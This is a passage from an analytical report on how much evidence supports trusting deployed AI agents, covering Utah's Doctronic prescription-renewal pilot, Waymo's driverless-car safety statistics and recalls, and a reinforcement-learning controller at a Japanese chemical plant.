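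Human reviewers catch only some of these cases. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when officers had to press a button to get advice. The model made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits, and in 67 of them the officer adopted it at least partly. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. The officers' own first drafts raised safety concerns in 547 visits, but the advice reduced the risk in only 118 of them. In Nigeria, too, health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the recommendations that brought their plans closer to the physician's. A system that acts on patients' behalf, such as the one that renews prescriptions in Utah, therefore needs a test of how many bad decisions its human reviewers stop.

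## Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals

Utah has approved an agent that can make medical decisions and act on them. Doctronic, a health technology start-up, built it to renew existing prescriptions and send them to the patient's pharmacy. The company and the state signed an agreement in October 2025, which the state announced on 6 January 2026. At first, a physician must approve each renewal. Later phases remove that step, so the state must decide how much evidence it needs before letting the agent act alone.

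The agent may only renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time, and it can't change the dose. It may renew about 190 drugs, mostly for common long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It can't renew injections or controlled substances (drugs with a risk of abuse, such as opioids).

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

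The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is signed despite its title, sets out the steps for a renewal. The patient first proves their identity through an outside service, then uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The agent reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. It then searches Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for more recent records. If another doctor has since changed the dose, the case goes to a physician.

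Next, the agent interviews the patient. It asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, new illnesses, recent blood tests and any other medicines the patient takes, and it checks for harmful interactions. Then it applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription or refers the case to a physician. Most renewals take a few minutes, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point.

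The agent gets most of its information from the patient, which is the system's weak point. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not whether their last kidney test was abnormal. In a May policy memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) concedes that missing records matter most in chronic disease, the pilot's main focus. The office argues that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memo it describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and asks for current laboratory results before any renewal of certain blood thinners that are also on the list.

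### What the state waived

Under the Utah Code, the state can let a company use AI despite a law or rule that might otherwise restrict it. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. It also won't discipline a Doctronic physician just for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the agent handled. In the later phases, a prescription may therefore name a physician who hasn't seen the request.

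Injured patients can still sue, and privacy law still applies. Federal law also applies, because Utah can't waive it. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends on the FDA keeping to that position.

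Doctronic's terms of service originally stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The May memo proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot. Companies in the programme may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must carry insurance or insure themselves. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that Doctronic has a malpractice policy for its AI, but that courts haven't yet settled who is responsible for an AI's medical errors.

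### The three phases

The agreement reduces the physician's part in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Reviews every renewal afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Reviews 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only a 10% sample in phase two, but under the agreement physicians review every renewal in that phase. The 10% figure probably belongs to phase three.

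The state has since tightened the requirements for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own, and the state must still approve the move. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, blood thinners could have advanced after physicians had checked only a handful of them, if most of the 250 prescriptions were for blood-pressure and cholesterol pills. The agreement lists at least nine classes of drugs. If the groups follow those classes, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

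### The first five months

Utah published the trial's first five months of data in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as complications or a need for new laboratory tests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. A second physician then read the disputed cases, and at least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. Physicians judged 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

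Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind these results, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The data probably cover fewer than 250 patients, because phase one was originally meant to cover 250 and the pilot was still in that phase after seven months. However, the state could have kept the pilot in phase one after it reached that number.

If there were 250 requests, the agent would have recommended 180 renewals. The first physician would have approved about 164 of them and questioned 16, and the second physician would have cleared about 11 of those 16. The 91% agreement rate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, or nearly 7 with only 100 requests.

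Based on these percentages, physicians wanted more information in about 258 of every 1,000 requests. The agent had referred 193 of these and recommended renewal in the other 65, so it caught about three-quarters of the doubtful requests. If we count only those of the 65 that the second physician also questioned, the share rises to about 90%. The true figure matters a great deal once nobody checks renewals in advance, because every doubtful request the agent misses then goes straight to the pharmacy.

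The overall agreement rate doesn't show this, because most renewal requests are fine. A program that renewed everything would have matched the first physician's decision in about 74% of cases, compared with about 85% for Doctronic's agent.

### A second opinion on one side only

The 97% agreement rate is biased in the agent's favor because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the agent. This review could change disagreements to agreements but not the reverse, so it could only raise the rate.

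The first physician questioned 9% of renewals. The second physician reviewed only those, and questioned 3% of all renewals and cleared the other 6%. If second physicians are as strict as first ones, they would also have questioned 9% of renewals had they read all of them. Both physicians questioned 3%, so the other 6% would have to be renewals that the first physician approved.

| | Second physician approves | Second physician questions |
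|---|---|---|
| **First physician approves** | 85% (estimate) | 6% (estimate) |
| **First physician questions** | 6% | 3% |

On this estimate, at least one physician approves 97% of the renewals, both approve 85%, and the two agree with each other 88% of the time. This is consistent with the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, which reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This favours the agent, because even a perfect system couldn't agree with both physicians when they disagree.

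The choice between the 91% and 97% agreement rates could decide whether an agent gets more autonomy. In a newer group of pilots, which let AI start treatments, Utah requires at least 95% agreement before a system can leave the first stage. Doctronic's agreement with the state lists the rates to track but sets no pass mark. Under the newer standard, Doctronic's system would fail on the first physician's verdict (91%) but pass on the combined one (97%).

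### Agreement as a stand-in for safety

Even a full second reading would only measure how often the physician agreed with the agent, which is a proxy for whether the decision was right. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner forgets to mention last week's fall and the agent doesn't ask about it, the physician sees nothing wrong and approves, so the two agree on a wrong decision. A related problem appeared in the Nigerian study of AI advice, where physicians who only read the notes saw a much larger benefit than those who had examined the patients.

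Reviewers may also lean towards the agent's answer because they see it first. The disputed 9% shows that they don't approve everything, but it doesn't measure how many bad renewals they miss. To find out, Doctronic could give some requests to physicians who haven't seen the agent's recommendation and who can question the patient themselves.

Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean danger either, since in most disputes the second physician didn't think the extra information was necessary. Doctronic also rated the risk in disputed cases using a published scale. In an update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the ratings ran from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to break the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thinks the safeguards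 make harm to typical users unlikely.

### How much the clean record proves

At the same three-month point, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state. By the rule of three, no serious harm in 250 cases would still allow a true rate of up to about 1.2%. No serious harm in 1,000 cases would lower that limit to 0.3%. If the true rate were 0.3%, a service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would seriously harm 300 patients a year. The actual rate for renewing familiar pills is presumably much lower, but the pilot's first two phases are too small to show it.

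The record so far also reflects the combined work of the agent and the physicians, because a physician approved every renewal. It depends on someone noticing any harm, since the agreement requires Doctronic to report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware" but doesn't require routine calls to patients like those in the Kenyan trial. A patient who ends up in hospital might never tell Doctronic, and the hospital might not connect the problem with the renewal.

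Phase three would make rare mistakes harder to find. Suppose 1,000 renewals a month include three harmful ones, which can be found only through physician review. A physician who reads a random 10% of the renewals has about a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the three. With a 5% sample, the chance is about 14%.

### The 99.2% match

Before the pilot, the main evidence for Doctronic's system was a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these results convinced the company's founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and also impressed the state. When the state announced the pilot, Deseret News (2026) listed the 99% match among its key points.

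The system's diagnosis differed from the clinician's in about 95 cases, but its treatment plan differed in only four. In roughly 90 cases, then, the two named different illnesses but were counted as agreeing on treatment. Some of this is reasonable, since many minor infections need the same rest and fluids. But it means that treatment plans could match easily, so the 99.2% is weak evidence of the system's judgement. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study.

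The urgent-care study has little bearing on renewals. An urgent-care visit is usually about a new complaint, which the patient can describe. In a renewal, the diagnosis already exists, and the prescriber must decide whether the drug still suits a patient whose kidneys, blood pressure or other medicines may have changed over months. Patients often can't feel those changes. Once the system moved to renewals, the first physician questioned 9% of its recommendations, compared with a 0.8% mismatch in the urgent-care study. The two figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that the system got worse, but it is a good reason not to cite the 99% figure as evidence about renewals.

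### Why Utah went ahead

Utah's main argument for the trial is access to care. All but five of its counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The May memo cites estimates that 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider and that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. His figure includes patients who can't afford the drug, and faster renewals wouldn't help them much.

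Utah also wants to find out whether its rules need to change, and it can't learn that without letting somebody try automated renewals. But the early reports contain more information about safety than about benefits. The state's three-month update included only anecdotes about benefits, such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages. The state had put off most measurements of benefits until later phases.

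In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), Doctronic's founders predict that an AI consultation costing a few dollars today will cost pennies in a few years, which would turn the shortage of care into an engineering problem. Based on the pilot's data, physicians' time seems likely to limit scale more than computing will. Out of 1,000 requests in phase three, physicians would still handle 280 referrals and review 36 to 72 of the renewals. Needing physicians for only about a third of requests would be a large saving if the agent is safe, but much smaller than the fall in the price of computing.

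Adam Oskowitz, the other founder, says the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it eliminated every overly cautious referral, the 280 would fall to about 193. But a less cautious agent would probably also renew more prescriptions that physicians want to question, and the changed system would need testing again. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has warned of this kind of "scope creep", where a product changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny.

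### The call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical assessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still checking every renewal. This is a good answer about phase one, but it doesn't address the Board's main worry about renewals without a physician's assessment, which are the purpose of the later phases.

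The May memo gives a better reply by comparing the agent with current practice. Clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without asking the prescriber. The Board describes how renewals should work, but the agent might well be more thorough than a busy doctor clearing a queue. However, the memo acknowledges that there is little national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals, and that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can see the patient. The state would learn much more than it can from agreement rates if it randomly assigned willing patients to the agent or to ordinary renewal and tracked their health.

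When medical records were missing, the memo recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients to share them or have a free video visit, and to record the reason if they declined. Requiring patients to do one or the other would be safer, but it would exclude many people without a regular doctor, whom the pilot is most likely to help. The memo also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal and see a physician after about 90 days. The state later removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache pills.

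In a June letter to the Board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine specialists and students, argued that agreement rates alone don't establish safety. It said evaluators should also look for missed problems, medication errors and unequal effects across patient groups. It warned of automation bias, clinicians' tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much, and wanted independent evidence before any move to autonomous renewal. The five-month data don't meet that standard, and the state hasn't claimed that they do.

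Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises a commentary in which Mello objected that the state had little evidence on performance before launch and no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the findings. But *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, quotes her as saying that the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand". The state has since published results and started an independent review, and its slides list Mello among its healthcare AI advisers.

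### The programme in October 2026

Doctronic's initial term ran until October 2026, and the state has to decide whether to extend it. The state's FAQ, which by then included the stricter rule for leaving phase one, doesn't mention any group of medicines that has moved to phase two or give results from the independent review. So after nearly a year, the public evidence is still about an agent that needs a physician to approve every renewal.

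The state has approved four more companies. Legion Health's agent renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, and August AI will handle routine renewals. Expect Fitness will design exercise plans for women who need pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health goes furthest, because its system diagnoses acne from photographs and medical information and issues new prescriptions.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician will approve each prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients. The system will then issue prescriptions on its own. Physicians will review these daily for the next 500 patients, then check a sample each week. The system can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and only to adults without severe acne. By Nolla's own measure, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. Sara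 Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, questions whether the system is a medical device that needed FDA review first.

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also signed on by 9 October. New applicants must now pass review by outside evaluators as well as the state's own clinical reviewers. The state has asked the Medical Licensing Board to help it assess about 40 more proposals.

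## Waymo's record on public roads

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. The cars already drive themselves in public at speeds that can kill, whereas Utah's agent still needs a physician to approve every renewal. Unlike the clinical agents, the cars have a record of hundreds of millions of miles and a ready benchmark, since American states already count human drivers' crashes and miles.

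Waymo's results show what a long operating record can establish, but they aren't evidence that other agents, such as those built on language models, are safe. Waymo built its software for one job, with a handful of possible actions such as steering and braking, in areas the company chooses, whereas a language-model agent in a hospital may face any request that somebody can type. When Waymo's software can't handle a situation, the car can also usually stop, which is often safe. A hospital agent that stops halfway through changing a patient's drugs may leave the patient worse off.

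### Crashes per million miles

Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) includes this figure and also reports a 95% reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death. Waymo breaks down the injury crashes by area on its safety data page.

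| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. This is decent evidence of flexibility, at least among large American cities without much snow. It also means the size of the reduction in crashes depends heavily on how Waymo calculates the benchmark.

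Waymo takes its own crash data from reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For human drivers, it takes crash counts from police records in the same counties and divides them by official estimates of miles driven. It excludes freeways for both groups and counts crashes regardless of fault.

Waymo then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their citywide average is 2.8. If Waymo does four-fifths of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.2. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for the time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages. The benchmark may therefore be too low if Waymo's cars do more of their driving late at night than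 people do, since human crash rates are higher then.

The last step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human count by 0.68. Without this correction, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The correction is reasonable, but the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, and that comparison doesn't use the correction.

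Chance explains very little of the gap. Waymo's rates imply about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 79% to 85%. For crashes causing serious injury or death, Waymo's rates imply 3, compared with 58 expected. The interval for that reduction is wider, from 85% to 99%.

These intervals account for chance variation but not for errors in the benchmark. Announcing the results, Waymo (2026) called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That figure is the difference between the expected and actual numbers of injury crashes, and it would be about 510 without the correction for unreported crashes.

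Waymo's researchers published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, with results after 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The company also offers its data for download, so outsiders can check the arithmetic and try different assumptions.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers, dealt with unreported crashes differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that driverless-car companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This removed minor scrapes, so they could compare the rest with police records for human drivers without scaling those records up to account for unreported crashes.

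After duplicates, car parks and human-driven cars were excluded, 736 crashes remained. Only 22% of these passed this test, even when doubtful cases were counted as passing. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the crashes that passed, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

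The judgements are subjective and rely on the companies' own descriptions. Teoh and colleagues found signs of police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had judged too minor to report. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless cars, the count might be missing about 49 of their crashes. Adding all 49 would still leave Waymo's crash rate about 44% below the human rate.

The method matters most in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the difference. Another likely reason is that the IIHS benchmark averages over the whole urban area, including quieter places where Waymo drove less. The IIHS benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's would be about 4.6 even without the correction for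 unreported crashes. The IIHS average may be unfair to Waymo, but the large gap between the two benchmarks is a good reason not to rely on the 90% figure for San Francisco.

The types of crash also fit the claim that the cars drive well. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. Front-to-rear injury crashes showed a smaller reduction, with 88 compared with 169 expected, so they make up about half of Waymo's total. In the IIHS sample, Waymo's cars were struck from behind in 13 two-vehicle crashes and struck the car in front in only two. An automated driver can avoid most of its own mistakes but has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

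Waymo's record doesn't automatically apply to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found that Waymo's was lower than the human benchmark, while Cruise's was significantly higher. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023, the same month one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies don't publish enough mileage data.

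### Empty cars and drunk drivers

About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. An empty car has no occupant to injure, so some of the reduction in injuries does not come from better driving. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated this effect using driverless crashes from several companies. Somebody was hurt in 28% of those crashes, compared with 66% of comparable crashes of human-driven cars. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had passengers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in how often a crash causes injury.

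Jang studied how severe crashes were, not how often they happened, so the finding doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's 82% reduction disappears. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to pedestrians and people in other cars. Its better reply is that crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty cars can't be the main explanation.

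Some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Beating it doesn't show that a car drives as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. The average is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace typical driving. A sober passenger choosing between a Waymo and their own car would want a comparison with careful drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate.

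Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than recent models, which have better safety equipment. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains very little of the difference.

### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they need a longer record. Kalra and Paddock used the exact version of the rule of three to calculate how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

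n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million

Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost reach that total, but the formula applies only if nobody has died. Waymo's data page gives no separate count of fatal crashes, and the company says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Any or all of its three crashes with serious injury or worse could have been fatal, leaving aside any crash for which it couldn't obtain a police report. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and three deaths to about 710 million.

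The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets. Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways. At that rate, about 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers covering Waymo's distance would be involved in about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars were equally dangerous, the chance of three or fewer fatal crashes would be about 15%, of two or fewer 6%, and of one or none 2%. Waymo's cars therefore appear to be involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers over the same distance, but whether the difference is statistically significant by the usual standard depends on how many of those three crashes were fatal.

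Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Waymo added about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or roughly 4 million a week. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

Simulation can provide some of the missing evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software avoids familiar human mistakes, but it can't reveal deaths that the software might cause in ways no human driver would.

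### Miles driven by older software

All these calculations treat 271 million miles as the record of one driver, although Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions. If each update reset the count to zero, reaching 275 million miles at 4 million a week would take about 16 months. A company that updated its software more often than that would never reach that total.

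Waymo replies that safety researchers often pool different versions of a technology, and that recent miles make up most of its total. The reduction in injury crashes has also been steady, at 82% after 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. If the reduction over the latest 100 million miles had been only 70%, the overall figure would have fallen to about 78%. So the updates don't seem to have made the cars worse on average.

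A steady average doesn't show that the next update is safe. Before releasing software, Waymo tests it on simulated conflicts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one such evaluation, which used more than 13,000 scenarios. The new version met the standard overall but did worse than the previous one in a group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing in front of the car. Engineers traced this to harder and earlier braking. An update that helps in most situations can do harm in a few, and simulated tests can find those situations before anyone is hurt, but only if the scenarios include them.

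Monitoring after release works well for common harms. At current rates, Waymo's fleet has two to three injury crashes a week, so about a month of driving would probably reveal a doubling. Crashes with serious injury or worse have occurred about once in 90 million miles, or once every five months, so an update that doubled their number could go unnoticed for a year or more. Miles driven on earlier software therefore remain useful evidence to the extent that tests show the new software behaves like the old. They are least useful for the situations the update was meant to change.

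### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025. In May 2026, it paused them nationwide after cars drove into construction zones. The following month, it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that had driven past signs closing the ramps. Recalls of this kind usually involve a software update. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

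On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The department found "recurring incursions" by Waymo's cars "into active construction zones" despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. It says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

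The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, which excludes freeways. Even a freeway comparison might have missed the problem, because a car that drives through a work site without hitting anyone doesn't appear in injury statistics. Regulators were right to treat the near misses as evidence, since road workers on a closed carriageway don't expect traffic. It is more worrying that the problem came back after a recall. Waymo had evidently fixed how its cars handle some kinds of closure, but not their general ability to recognise one.

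In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses about 20 times since the start of the school year. Several of these incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. The company issued a recall that December. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, so the incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are worse on average, but most people can obey a bus's stop sign once they understand the rule.

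Crash statistics also omit other failures. The Verge reported that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. If someone had died because of the delay, the death would not have counted as a Waymo crash. A fuller measure of safety would include how often the cars block emergency vehicles, enter closed roads and commit violations near school buses, each as a share of the times they encounter that situation.

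### One fault in thousands of cars

On 20 November, Waymo announced two more recalls, one for a fault involving closed freeway lanes and the other for a fault at junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane fault but had reportedly already released an update for the other.

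Human drivers make different mistakes, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly. Cars that run the same software may all misread it, which could explain why three of them entered the same closure. Shared software also has a large advantage, because a successful correction reaches every car, whereas each new human driver has to learn the lesson again.

A good safety record is less reassuring when the whole fleet can share a fault. The usual confidence intervals assume that crashes are independent, so they don't account for a bad update that affects every car at once. If an update raised the rate of injury crashes tenfold, the fleet would go from fewer than three a week to about 27, and no one could have predicted the increase from the previous 271 million miles.

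Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the damage but gives little information. If 1% of the fleet received that same faulty update, those cars would together drive about 40,000 miles a week. Even at ten times the normal rate of injury crashes, the first one would take nearly four weeks on average. Waymo therefore has to look for earlier signs, such as hard braking or cars that stop for no clear reason.

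### The people behind the cars

A Waymo car can ask a remote worker for help with a confusing scene. Waymo says the worker supplies information and the car still does the driving. Reimer objects to calling this autonomous, because there are "a lot of human components behind the scenes". Waymo's record reflects the combined performance of the cars and the staff, so it isn't evidence of how the cars would perform with fewer staff per car, or with none.

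The power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how this arrangement can fail. Traffic lights went dark across a large part of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late. Waymo suspended its service while the city dealt with the outage.

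Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 20 remote workers can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On a normal day, the fleet sends 10 requests a minute and nobody waits. If a power cut raises this to 100 a minute, 600 cars will be waiting after ten minutes. The last of them will wait another 15 minutes for an answer, possibly in the middle of a junction.

Staffing for the average day is therefore not enough, and staffing for the worst day would remove much of the saving from having no drivers. The alternative is cars that need less help in situations that affect many of them at once. To judge whether the service can grow safely, regulators would need to know how often cars request help, how long they wait and how many cars each worker supports, both on ordinary days and in emergencies. Waymo's safety data page includes none of these figures.

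## AI control of chemical plants and power grids

Chemical plants have run largely on automatic control for decades. Simple controllers hold each temperature, pressure and liquid level near a target by moving valves, and more advanced software coordinates the targets. A separate safety system shuts equipment down when readings become dangerous, whatever the other software is doing. Human operators deal with failed pumps and other disturbances that the software can't handle.

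Engineers are trying to hand two parts of the operators' job to AI. The first is constantly adjusting a few valves that conventional software controls poorly, which a learned controller has done at a Japanese plant since 2022. The second is diagnosing faults and choosing a response, which language-model agents have so far done almost entirely in simulation.

### Two valves in Yokkaichi

Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, developed the Japanese controller for a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant, formerly owned by the chemical company JSR, now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so the column works well only if its liquid level stays steady. The column is heated partly by waste heat from other processes and partly by steam. The supply of waste heat varies,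 and a sudden shower can upset the balance. Conventional controllers couldn't handle these changes, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa.

Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions score well. Trial and error on a real distillation column would be dangerous, so engineers built a simulator. About 30 learning trials were enough, according to a Yokogawa vice president in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. The engineers then checked the controller's choices against live data and past records, including records from periods when something had gone wrong. For six months the controller only suggested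 valve settings, which operators entered themselves if they agreed.

The controller then took over the valves and ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, until the plant shut down for maintenance. Nobody had to step in, and all the product met its specification. At their previous rate, operators would have adjusted the valves about 3,400 times in that time.

The plant kept its alarms, its emergency shut-off and its interlocks, which block or force an action when a reading goes out of bounds. Fixed rules limited the settings the controller could choose, and operators could switch it off and return to the ordinary system. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

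### The 40% saving and four years of use

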